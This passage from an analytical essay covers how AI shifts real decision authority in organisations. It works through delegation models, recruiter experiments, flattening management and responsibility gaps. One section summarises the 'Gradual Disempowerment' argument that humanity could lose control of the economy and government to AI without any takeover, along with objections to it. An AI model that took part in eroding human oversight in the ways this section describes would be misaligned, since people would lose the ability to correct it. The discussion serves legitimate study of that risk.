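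Hill accepts that a short summary can still keep the assumptions, doubts and disagreements that matter, and wants researchers to compare AI summaries with those that people write in their normal work. The lender could run a small version of this test by taking 100 old files in which an officer had recorded a serious doubt, having colleagues and the software each summarise them, and counting how many of the doubts a supervisor could still find in each set of summaries.

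## Delegation: the right to decide and actual control

A supervisor who receives a one-page summary can usually still ask for the whole file. He will do so only if he expects to learn enough to justify the time, and the better his advisers are, the less he can expect to learn from it. He may therefore end up deciding very few cases himself, even though he still has the right to decide them.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built the standard economic model of how the right to decide becomes separated from actual control. They observe that shareholders have limited control over a company's board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. At each level, someone with formal authority leaves real authority to someone better informed. A superior can always overrule a subordinate,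 but has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same result.

### A model of who really decides

Suppose a supervisor at the small-business lender has to choose a repayment plan for each borrower who has fallen behind. The best plan would recover $10,000, but some plans would make things worse, so if he knows nothing about a case, he should leave the loan alone rather than pick a plan at random. He can investigate the case himself, and an adviser, either an officer or software, may also propose a plan.

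Who decides depends on three numbers. The first is E, the chance that the supervisor learns which plan is best from his own investigation. The second is e, the chance that the adviser works out what the plans would do and so has one to propose. The third is α, the share of these proposals that suit the supervisor. The rest gain the lender nothing. A proposal might not suit him because the adviser is an officer who prefers a plan that takes her less work, or a program whose designers built it to predict something slightly different from what the lender wants.

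If the supervisor knows the best plan, he chooses it whatever the adviser proposes. If he doesn't, he accepts the adviser's proposal, since it may well be right and the alternative is to do nothing. If neither of them knows anything, he leaves the loan alone. With B standing for the $10,000 at stake, his expected gain is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of investigating.

Investigating brings less and less. The first phone call may tell him a lot, and the tenth very little. A simple cost with this property is ½BE², so each small increase in E costs him BE per unit. The same increase gains him (1 − αe)B per unit, because his own investigation adds nothing when the adviser would have proposed the right plan anyway. He should stop where the two are equal, which gives

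E = 1 − αe.

Suppose that 90% of the adviser's proposals suit the lender (α = 0.9), and that the lender replaces an adviser who is informed half the time with one that is informed 95% of the time.

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor knows the best plan and decides | 55% | 14.5% |
| Adviser's proposal stands | 22.5% | 81.2% |
| Neither knows, so nothing happens | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Expected gain per case, after costs | $6,000 | $8,700 |

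The supervisor has the same rights in both columns, but real authority has passed to the adviser. He investigates less because investigating has become a poor use of his time, not because of automation bias, and the lender is better off as a result.

A heavier workload has the same effect. If more cases made each one twice as hard for the supervisor to investigate, the share of cases he actually decides would halve again, to about 7%. Aghion and Tirole also show that a supervisor checks less when a decision is urgent, and may not check at all if he trusts the adviser enough.

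This calculation simplifies their model by holding e fixed. In the original, a subordinate who expects her boss to overrule her puts less effort into finding a good proposal. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a firm can gain from keeping its managers somewhat overloaded, because a busy manager cannot interfere much and subordinates then put in more effort. Software doesn't reduce its effort when someone overrules it, so a fixed e describes it better than it describes an officer. A lender therefore gets no extra effort from its software by overloading the supervisor who checks it.

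### When the adviser is worse than it looks

The supervisor's choice depends on α, which he has to estimate. Suppose he believes that 90% of the software's proposals suit him, but the true figure is 60%, perhaps because the economy has changed since the software was trained. He should investigate enough to decide 43% of cases himself, but he still decides only 14.5%.

In 100 cases, the software makes 95 proposals, and 38 of them are unsuitable. The supervisor discovers five or six of these. If he still decided 55% of cases himself, as he did with the weaker adviser, he would discover about 21. Because he trusts the software, he decides fewer cases himself and has fewer chances to discover that his trust is misplaced.

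He still sees some evidence that he is wrong about the software. If he were right, he would find only one or two unsuitable proposals in 100 cases, so a supervisor who kept count would eventually notice that there were too many. But many supervisors don't keep count, and one who finds a bad proposal every few weeks could easily attribute it to chance. The lender could instead have someone fully investigate a random sample of cases, which would give it an estimate of α without slowing down the rest.

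*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a more formal version of this, in which an organisation takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a process it has validated independently. The weight on the AI would depend mainly on how well its past output had performed in outside checks, not on its stated confidence. In simulations, this policy did best across AI systems of varying quality, although a simpler rule did better when the AI was persistently poor. The simulations cannot show whether managers would follow such a policy when the AI expressed high confidence.

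Decisions also differ in how much checking they need. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, suggests stricter controls for tasks that nobody can undo, such as executing a trade, than for drafting an email. It also warns about chains in which AI agents pass a task from one to the next. Each agent may carry out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so a misunderstanding at the start can reach the end without anyone questioning it. Such a chain makes α harder for the supervisor to estimate, because he may not know which agent the proposal came from.

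### Whether a better AI can lead to worse decisions

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the same model to ask how an AI affects the effort of the person working with it. In their version, the AI investigates for the organisation at no extra cost and identifies the best option with probability E. The person learns the facts only by making an effort. If the AI has the final say and usually identifies the best option, she has little reason to make that effort, because her findings will seldom affect the decision.

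In their simplest example, she learns the facts with probability 1 − E when the AI has the final say. As a share of what is at stake, the organisation's gain is then

E + (1 − E)²α.

With α = 0.9, the organisation gains 0.9 without AI. An AI that finds the answer half the time lowers the gain to 0.725, because she now knows the answer only half the time too. The AI has to find the answer in about 89% of cases to match the gain without AI. A perfect AI would raise the gain to 1.

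The example assumes that the person always finds the answer when she works alone and cuts her effort by one point for every point the AI improves. Real employees are less diligent and probably adjust their effort less when the AI improves. Athey and colleagues show that an organisation always gains from a better AI if people's effort responds only weakly to it, or if their aims differ enough from the organisation's.

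Where a person's effort matters and responds strongly to how the AI is used, the organisation has several options. It can leave the final say with the person, who then works harder because the AI cannot overrule her. It can choose an AI less reliable than the best available, so that she stays alert. In theory, it could use an "antagonistic" AI, which recommends options she dislikes so much that she investigates to avoid them. A lender would have trouble explaining either of the last two options to its regulator, and paying loan officers for accurate decisions seems a more natural way to keep them working. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that "organizations need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their job.

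In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 job applications, the first 12 for practice, and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that had measured this ability, so Dell'Acqua could mark every decision right or wrong. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

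| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score out of 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, and followed the system's advice less often. They also did slightly better, but only the score out of 10, which takes account of how confident recruiters were in each decision, shows much sign of a real difference (p ≈ 0.05). The gap of one percentage point in the share of correct decisions could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5).

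The time recruiters spent doesn't quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% system worked about as long as those with no AI, so it is hard to conclude that good AI made them less attentive. Those with the weaker system worked 50% longer than those with no AI, perhaps because doubtful advice takes time to weigh up. The models of Aghion and Tirole and of Athey and colleagues both predict instead that any useful adviser reduces effort.

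Collins (2024) raises two further objections in *Human-AI collaboration*. The recruiters read that one system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have mattered more than the systems' accuracy. The better system would also have been right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. Collins concludes that for a simple prediction task like this, the employer should remove the recruiters instead of trying to keep them attentive. The experiment did not test work in which employees know something that the software doesn't.

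### Explaining decisions made by the system

In the models, whoever holds real authority at least belongs to the same organisation as the person who signs, and both share the result. Employees can also lose control of a decision and still have to explain it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about decision software they used at work. Some of that software may have followed fixed rules. Six of the workers were in healthcare, five in banking, and five in management or in jobs scheduled by software.

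The doctors had both authority and accountability. Their systems flagged possible problems on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and a radiologist said the human still made the final decision. The doctors wanted the software to help them check its output, for example by warning them that a scan's poor quality might have affected its reading.

The bankers had neither formal nor real authority over many loans. An automated underwriting system approved or refused the application, and the banker told the customer. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it", one of them said. Customers wanted to know what they could change to get a loan, but the system often gave the banker little more than a refusal. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical or natural disaster. The managers would have judged these customers differently, but the system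 gave them little opportunity to add that information.

In the third group, the software's output became the default. An HR director could formally reject a recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". An employee at a restaurant or retail chain said someone came in each week to check that the crew followed the automated schedule. The crew would comply for a while and then go back to doing what they preferred, so they had more real authority than the schedule implied.

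Lee and colleagues call the bankers' situation "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for outcomes they no longer control. The interviews show that this happens, but not how often. They also cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the type of work, because all the doctors were in the first situation and all the bankers in the second. Bankers had to explain head-office lending rules long before AI, and may have understood those rules no better than they understand the software, although they could phone a human credit department about a case like the customer with the medical bankruptcy.

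### From many delegations to a loss of human control

An organisation that regrets delegating a decision can usually take it back, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity as a whole might not be able to. They say a long series of delegations, each reasonable for whoever makes it, could leave people without meaningful influence over the economy, governments and culture, even if no AI system seized power or sought it. The argument is conceptual and rests on six claims, some much stronger than others.

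Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that markets and states broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and the share paid for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. One objection is that these systems serve some people far better than others, and have at times served many appallingly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but their argument needs only the weaker claim that people would fare worse if these systems did not depend on them.

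The argument rests mainly on firms' need for workers and governments' need for taxpayers. This need gives people influence over society in addition to the influence they exert deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. A state that drew its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. One objection is that states already support many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners, so usefulness cannot be the only thing that protects people. But pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Nobody has yet seen a society that needs almost no human labour, so the argument is hard to confirm or refute.

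Kulveit and colleagues next argue that as AI replaces human work and judgement, both kinds of influence will weaken. This argument depends on competition. In the model of the lender, the supervisor gave up control because doing so was worthwhile. If rival lenders do the same and decide faster and more cheaply, a lender that insists on close human oversight may lose its customers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If these teams' work reflects human values less well, those values lose influence even while a person takes part in every decision.

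The strength of this pressure depends on whether oversight costs more than it is worth. In many experiments, people overruled a system that was more accurate than they were and made the results worse, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But a lender that never checks its software may turn away hundreds of good borrowers, and a competitor that checks could win them. Governments can also require every firm to provide oversight, so that no firm loses by doing so.

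The podcast host Rob Wiblin raised another objection with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors. If people own all the AI systems, they also receive the profits, so it is not obvious that they become poorer or weaker. The paper responds by distinguishing two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people remain rich but direct a shrinking share of what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", they can no longer afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is at least possible, since Aghion and Tirole's shareholders own a company but control few of its decisions, although they can replace the board and sometimes do.

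The fourth claim is that where society already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, replies that this depends on the AI. People are often selfish and incompetent, and the notes suggest that handing decisions to an AI that reliably shares human aims could increase people's effective control. If so, refusing to hand them over might be a mistake. Park's experiments with business dilemmas give this reply some support, since models with alignment training seldom gave way to commercial pressure, though how often varied by vendor. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud argues that even if everyone had an AI perfectly aligned with them, competition between the AIs' owners could still push them all towards a result none of them wanted.

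Kulveit and colleagues also claim that a loss of influence in one area will spread to others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend money to change laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Influence can also spread in the other direction, as when voters elect a government that taxes those companies. One objection is that people could deal with such problems as they emerged, which they might not be able to do in a sudden AI takeover. The paper's best answer is that people may not see a problem. During relative disempowerment, growth would be high and most people might be comfortable, so few of them would vote for a change of course.

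The final claim, that these losses would combine into a permanent one, goes furthest beyond the evidence. Kulveit and colleagues regard this outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity would lose its long-term potential even if people survived. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that for the loss to be permanent, people would have to lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, not just depend on AI or lose control temporarily. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *Gradual Disempowerment* agrees with much of the argument but expects power to end up with a small group of people, or with misaligned AI, rather than slipping away from everyone.

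Organisations do take back decisions they have delegated, as the Dutch police did when they phased out their crime-prediction system. The police could do this because they still had officers who knew how to plan patrols without it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to train fewer people for tasks that AI seems likely to take over, and workers to stop learning them. A lender that had employed no case officers for ten years would still have the right to switch off its software, but it would have nobody to assess loan applications.

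### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies disagreed about whether people should deliberately hand decisions over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

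According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for formal authority, since a law can let software drive a car without letting it write the traffic code. It is less clear for real authority, because a government that relies on AI to draft and assess its traffic code may be in the same position as the lender's supervisor. Approving one loan is also a task, but if most lenders use the same few systems for it, those systems largely determine which businesses can open. Democratic control of the result would then depend on whether legislators, or people working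 for them, still investigated enough to know when to disagree.

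## Hierarchy: layers of management and who sits in them

Senior executives depend on middle managers to collect facts from below, settle some questions themselves and refer the rest upward. If AI can collect and condense the facts, a company may need fewer middle managers. It is harder to predict whether their subordinates would then decide more for themselves, or whether executives, knowing more about the work below them, would take decisions back.

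In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast that information technology would thin out middle management and recentralise control under executives. The usual reasoning was that middle managers mostly carried information between executives and operations, which a computer could do instead. *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* (Zannetos and Sertel, 1970) lists them among several authors who expected computers to centralise organisations.

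Middle management grew for decades despite predictions that it would shrink. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker recalled that a twenty-year boom in middle management began just as experts were predicting the end of middle managers. Drucker made a similar prediction in the 1980s and was wrong too. The number of American managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90% between 1983 and 2014, according to Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016). The workforce also grew in those years, but *What's the Future of Middle Management?* (Gavett and Sawhney, 2025) reports that middle managers' share of it rose as well. Research did little to explain this growth. *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997) describes thirty years of inconsistent findings on whether computers reduced or increased the number of middle managers.

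### Why computers can push decisions up or down

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano explained layers of management with a theory of "knowledge hierarchies". Most problems in a company are routine, and a few are rare and difficult. Teaching every worker to solve the rare ones would be wasteful, because each worker would seldom use the knowledge. So workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to an expert, who spends her day on them. Each question takes up the expert's time, so a company has to weigh the expense of teaching workers more against the time experts would spend helping them.

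The small-business lender fits this pattern, since its officers refer only about 20% of their files. A supervisor handles as many referred files in a day as an officer does ordinary ones, so four supervisors can serve 20 officers.

New technology can make knowledge easier to acquire, so that officers solve more problems alone and decisions move down. It can also make communication easier, in which case officers can ask for help more often and need to know less, so decisions move up. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* reports that Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found both patterns in 2014. Companies that used communication technology such as intranets tended to give workers less autonomy. In companies that used information technology such as planning or computer-aided design systems, workers had more autonomy and plant managers had more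 people reporting to them.

A language model can make it easier both to find an answer and to refer a question to a supervisor. An officer can ask it how to treat seasonal income instead of asking her supervisor. She can also use it to reduce a sixty-page file to a question he can answer in two minutes, so he can decide more cases. The theory therefore makes no general prediction about AI, because the direction of the effect depends on how a company uses it.

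### What happens when experts have to check the AI

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) adds the cost of checking AI's work to Garicano's theory. Generative AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers, so the person checking has to understand the subject. The paper distinguishes four ways to use generative AI.

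| | AI does the task | AI helps a person do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers** | AI handles routine cases and workers check them. The company hires fewer but more skilled workers. | AI helps workers with cases beyond their knowledge, and experts check the results. The company hires less skilled workers. |
| **Experts** | AI answers workers' questions and experts check the resulting work. The company hires less skilled workers. | AI helps experts answer faster. The company hires less skilled workers. |

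Suppose the lender lets AI decide the 20 easiest of every 100 files. Checking a file takes an officer 40% as long as deciding it, one in ten is wrong, and redoing a wrong one takes 80% as long. The officers' work falls from 100 files' worth to

80 + 20 × (0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 89.6,

so 18 officers can do what 20 did. The hard files haven't changed, so the lender still needs four supervisors, and the span of control narrows from 5 to 4.5. But with fewer officers to pay, the lender can afford more knowledgeable ones. In the model, it would hire officers who can decide 89% of files alone. They refer only about 11 files in 100, which leaves work for two supervisors, and the span widens to more than 8.

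Suppose the AI assists officers instead, and can help with half of the files that an officer could not decide alone. Officers can't check work they don't understand, so supervisors check these files, which takes them 40% as long as deciding a referred file. The lender's cheapest choice is to hire less experienced officers who can decide only 56 of every 100 files alone. The AI helps with 22 of the other 44, and 22 go to a supervisor. For every 100 files, the supervisors' work rises from the equivalent of 20 referred files to 30.8 (22 + 22 × 0.4), so the lender needs six supervisors for its 20 officers. The span narrows from 5 officers per supervisor to about 3.

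Xu and colleagues' formulas only partly support their conclusion that under all four arrangements the span narrows at first and widens later, once the AI is good enough. When AI takes over workers' tasks, the span narrows at first only if workers used to solve fewer than half of their problems alone; when it assists them, only if they used to solve more than half. The lender's officers decided 80% alone, so assistance would narrow its span at first, while automation would widen it as soon as the lender had changed whom it hires. If AI answers questions in the experts' place, the span always drops when the company adopts it, because experts must check the work of newly hired, less skilled staff.

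AI that does workers' tasks very reliably could leave a company with a single layer of highly skilled people who need no experts above them, whereas some experts always remain when AI assists workers instead.

The model assumes that workers refer a case because they don't know how to solve it, but many referrals have another cause. The officer in the baker's case thought the loan was sound but referred it because it was above her limit. AI would not reduce such referrals unless the lender also changed which loans she could approve.

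### From span of control to layers

The span of control largely determines how many layers of management a company needs. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, uses a simple formula for this. If a company has N workers and every manager has S people reporting to them, then

layers = log N ÷ log S, rounded up.

A company with 10,000 workers and a span of 6 needs 5.1 layers of management, which rounds up to six. With a span of 12 it needs 3.7, which rounds up to four, and the number of managers falls from about 2,000 to about 900. Because of the rounding, the company would then have to widen the span to 22 to remove another layer.

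Farach, who works at Microsoft, asks how wide a manager's span of control can become if AI takes over routine coordination but a person still has to make some consequential decisions. These are cases where the work could go in quite different directions and nobody can easily test the alternatives first. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft routine briefs, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story.

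Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week and has six subordinates, so each takes up 6 hours 40 minutes of her time, including two hours on consequential decisions. If AI halves the rest, each subordinate takes up 4 hours 20 minutes and she can supervise nine people. If AI eliminates the rest, she can supervise at most 20. In general, if each subordinate requires at least a share f of a manager's time, she can supervise at most 1/f people, and in this example f is 0.05. A company of 10,000 workers would therefore still need four layers of management, even with a perfect tool for everything except consequential decisions.

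Farach assumed this minimum rather than measuring it, so a company cannot use the model to find its own limit. The minimum may also fall. If the lender can test a new credit rule on thousands of old files, a choice that used to depend on a manager's judgement becomes partly a calculation. In one benchmark that Farach cites, AI models chose correctly between courses of action 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0% of the time when it would emerge only after substantial further work. The lower score suggests why people might keep making the second kind of decision for now, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much of a manager's week such decisions take.

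### Measured changes in companies

Two studies of American public companies have tested whether AI use is associated with flatter organisations. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (2022), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues used online CVs to count each company's AI specialists and sort its employees by seniority. They left out technology companies to focus on firms that use AI rather than make it. About 70% of employees were junior, 20% were team leaders or middle managers, and 11% were senior managers.

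They then compared how companies changed between 2010 and 2018. When one company's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its share of junior employees rose by 1.6 percentage points more on average, and its shares of middle and senior managers each fell by about 0.8 points relative to the other company's. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for company size, location and other characteristics. Companies that invested in AI also grew faster, so the managers' smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that any lost their jobs.

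In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) counted each company's layers by inferring its job ladder from the moves in employees' CVs. They treated jobs as part of the same layer if people seemed to move sideways between them. Across 1,491 companies, they found that a company had fewer layers when more of its job advertisements asked for AI skills, but the effect was small and uncertain. By their main estimate, a company with ten layers would lose one if the share of its advertisements asking for AI skills rose by about 17 percentage points. The results for all four of their measures of AI were significant only at the 10% level, and they describe the tests as under-powered.

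The number of management layers is hard to measure. Ewens and Giroud put the average at ten in their October 2025 draft and at six in a revised version. They still find that companies flatten after adopting AI.

Both studies mostly cover the years before companies had language models, when AI seems to have gone with a larger share of junior staff. Newer evidence suggests that generative AI has so far gone with a smaller share. Xu and colleagues cite research by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that companies adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters, mainly by hiring less, while senior employment barely changed. If a company with 70 juniors and 30 managers loses a tenth of its juniors, the junior share falls from 70% to 68%. Each manager then has slightly fewer people to manage, as the theory of early narrowing would predict.

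### Fewer managers can mean more control

None of these studies measured who makes the decisions, and the number of managers doesn't show this. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies* explains that software can reduce the number of managers either by helping each one monitor more people or by helping workers coordinate so that they need less managing. Decisions reliably move down to the workers only in the second case.

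*Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* tested this idea on non-AI tools such as Jira and Smartsheet, which let teams plan and track shared work. Among 3,017 American public companies between 2010 and 2019, those that adopted such a tool later had a share of managers about 3% lower than they otherwise would have had, equivalent to a drop from 20% of employees to about 19.4%. Their job advertisements for non-managers also mentioned skills such as teamwork and independent decision-making 5–7% more often. The study treats this as a sign that workers were deciding more for themselves, but the evidence is indirect, since employers can advertise for independence and allow little of it at work.

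AI could give loan officers more independence or senior managers more control. An officer who can look up the credit policy and check her own reasoning needs her supervisor less. But a head of lending with a dashboard of every officer's overrides can question any of them without going through a supervisor. The lender could remove its supervisors in either case, and its organisation chart would look the same. When AI filters applications, the credit-policy team gains much of the control, although no officers report to it.

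Some executives describe AI in terms close to the 1958 forecast. In *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026), Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer of the consulting firm West Monroe, says that chief executives now learn things as fast as anyone in the team, so "you don't really need a translator". That could give executives more control, but only over what they have time to look at. An executive who reads one summary of 500 decisions may have less control over them than the managers she removed had.

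### Company announcements and cost-cutting

The restructurings companies have announced are more dramatic than the measured effects. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, August 2025) reported that companies such as Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey were removing management layers, merging departments or using AI agents for routine work. In 2026 the internet company Cloudflare cut about 20% of its staff while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that most of those laid off were "measurers", by which he meant middle managers and staff in finance, legal work and internal auditing. Meta gave one new AI engineering division 50 employees per manager, according to *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

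Surveys suggest that flattening goes beyond a few technology companies. In a Korn Ferry survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide, about 41% said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year. Goldman nevertheless describes the trend as "far from mainstream" and says the biggest changes are still concentrated in technologically advanced companies. Lichtenberg puts the average American manager's span at 12 but credits the data to both the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Gallup, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

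Payroll records are better evidence that managers now oversee more people, though not that AI caused the change. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* reports that 8,500 small businesses analysed by the payroll company Gusto had nearly six workers per manager, up from just over three in 2019. Restaurants and other service businesses changed first, when wages and interest rates rose after the pandemic. Many didn't replace managers who left. AI seems to have caused little of this, since it had few uses in running a restaurant when the trend began.

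Cost-cutting is also a plausible explanation at large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all reduced management, but Axios notes that it isn't clear whether AI is doing the managers' work. The companies are spending huge sums on AI and need to save money elsewhere. If they cut managers to help pay for AI, a company that copied them would lose its managers and have nothing to do their work.

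One way to separate the explanations is to compare companies that adopted AI with similar companies that faced the same costs but did not adopt it. Ewens and Giroud came closest by following the same companies over time, and found only a small effect. The announcements and surveys from 2026 show that many companies are removing managers and that some executives give AI as the reason, but they include no such comparison.

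### Checking and escalation with fewer layers

A layer of managers costs money and slows decisions, but it also catches problems. Ewens and Giroud found that companies with more layers had higher overheads, yet were more profitable and had less volatile share prices and operations than others of similar size in the same industry. This fits Garicano's view of managers as problem solvers, though stable companies may find it easier to keep many layers. In the revised version of their paper, Ewens and Giroud found that flatter companies coped better with the shock of Covid-19, perhaps because they could change course faster. Gusto found that industries with more managers had higher productivity, but this too is only a correlation.

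Removing a layer can improve the information that reaches the top, since it removes one of the summaries in which caveats get lost. It is riskier for cases that need a decision from above. Suppose the lender buys a tool that prepares referred files, so that each supervisor can clear 4.5 a day instead of two. Eight files still arrive each day, two for each of the four supervisors. The head of lending sees that the supervisors are idle more than half the time and keeps only two, who now each receive four files a day.

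If files arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from referral to decision, in working days, is roughly

1 ÷ (files a supervisor can clear per day − files that arrive per day).

With four supervisors, this is 1 ÷ (4.5 − 2), or 0.4 days. With two, it is 1 ÷ (4.5 − 4), or two days. If referrals then rise by a tenth, to 4.4 a day for each supervisor, it becomes ten days. The time increases because supervisors have less spare time, which looked like waste but kept the queue short.

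Referrals may well rise just after the lender has cut its supervisors. As the example of AI assistance showed, less experienced officers refer more files and produce more work for supervisors to check. Xu and colleagues therefore warn companies against removing management layers in advance, which can create bottlenecks in exception handling and quality control just when they need experts most. Officers who know that a referral takes two weeks may also stop making them and accept whatever the software recommends. Supervisors can shorten the queue by investigating each file less, but then they keep only formal authority, and real authority passes to the software or the officer.

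Cloudflare's list of "measurers" includes internal auditors, whose job is to find other people's mistakes, so some cuts affect checking directly. AI may do much of an auditor's routine work, such as comparing every invoice with its contract. But a company that cuts both managers and auditors has fewer people who could notice what the AI misses.

The supply of people who can check decisions may also shrink. A manager with 12 subordinates has less time to train each one than a manager with six. Max Martina, the president of Cambridge Leadership Associates, told Goldman that the biggest risk would come in ten years, if fewer people had gained the experience to become senior experts. At the lender, supervisors learned to judge difficult loans by first deciding hundreds of easy ones as officers. If AI decides the easy loans and the lender hires only people who are already skilled, the lender saves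 money as long as it can find them, but it no longer trains any itself.

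## Diffusion of responsibility among people and systems

A lender that has cut its supervisors and auditors has fewer people who could notice a mistake, and it may also struggle to say who was responsible for one. Suppose its software has refused loans to garden centres for a year, though nearly all of them would have repaid. The case officers never saw the applications. The vendor built the model but made no lending decisions, the credit-policy team set only the cutoff, and the head of lending bought the software after a test that everyone considered adequate.

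Someone who says "nobody was responsible" could mean that everyone involved felt less responsible than they would have alone, and so took less care. They could mean that particular people were to blame, but outsiders cannot tell who. Or they could mean that no person deserves blame. These claims need different evidence. Psychologists can test how people feel and act, and investigators can trace who did what, but whether anyone deserves blame is partly a moral question that no experiment can settle.

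### Feeling less responsible

The idea that people feel less responsible when others are present comes from research on emergencies. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students join a discussion over an intercom, during which another participant seemed to have a seizure. Each student sat alone, and the other voices were recordings. Before the victim's voice cut out, 85% of the students who believed that only they could hear the seizure reported it, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were also listening.

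Darley and Latané explained this as a diffusion of responsibility, in which each student felt that the duty to act fell partly on the others. They inferred this feeling from whether students helped. The students had no assigned role, whereas a loan officer knows that checking the file is her job.

Adding a second check may not reduce errors, because each checker may rely on the other. Suppose an officer working alone would catch 80% of the errors in the software's memos. The lender adds a second reader, and each now catches only 55%. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.45 × 0.45, or about 80%, so the lender pays for a second reader without catching more errors. These numbers are invented, but in the flight-simulator experiments a second crew member did not detectably reduce errors either.

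Software is less obviously able than another person to take on a share of responsibility, since nobody can reproach or dismiss it. People may still behave as if it could.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

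Thompson preferred to judge each person's responsibility separately. He asked whether something a person did or failed to do contributed to the outcome and, if so, whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion and whether that was a good enough excuse. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because a minister may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that treats a junior clerk like the person who wrote the policy and lets people who could have acted differently avoid individual blame.

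Those questions can help narrow down who was responsible in the garden-centre case. Perhaps an analyst noticed that the training data included hardly any garden centres but did not mention it. Perhaps the head of lending turned down a proposal to approve a few refused applicants as a test. Each could have prevented many of the refusals, though neither caused them alone.

AI can make it harder to find out who was responsible for a decision by adding people to the chain, some of whom work for other companies and can refuse to explain their model. It can also make this easier, because a log can show which version of the model scored a loan application and who last changed the cutoff, whereas a supervisor's private reasons for refusing a loan may leave no trace. The problem of many hands is partly a lack of records, and an organisation can choose to keep them.

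### The responsibility gap

Even with a complete record, there may be nobody who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. With a fixed program, the person responsible is usually the manufacturer who wrote a faulty rule or the operator who misused the machine. But a learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, in ways that neither of them can predict. It would then be unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

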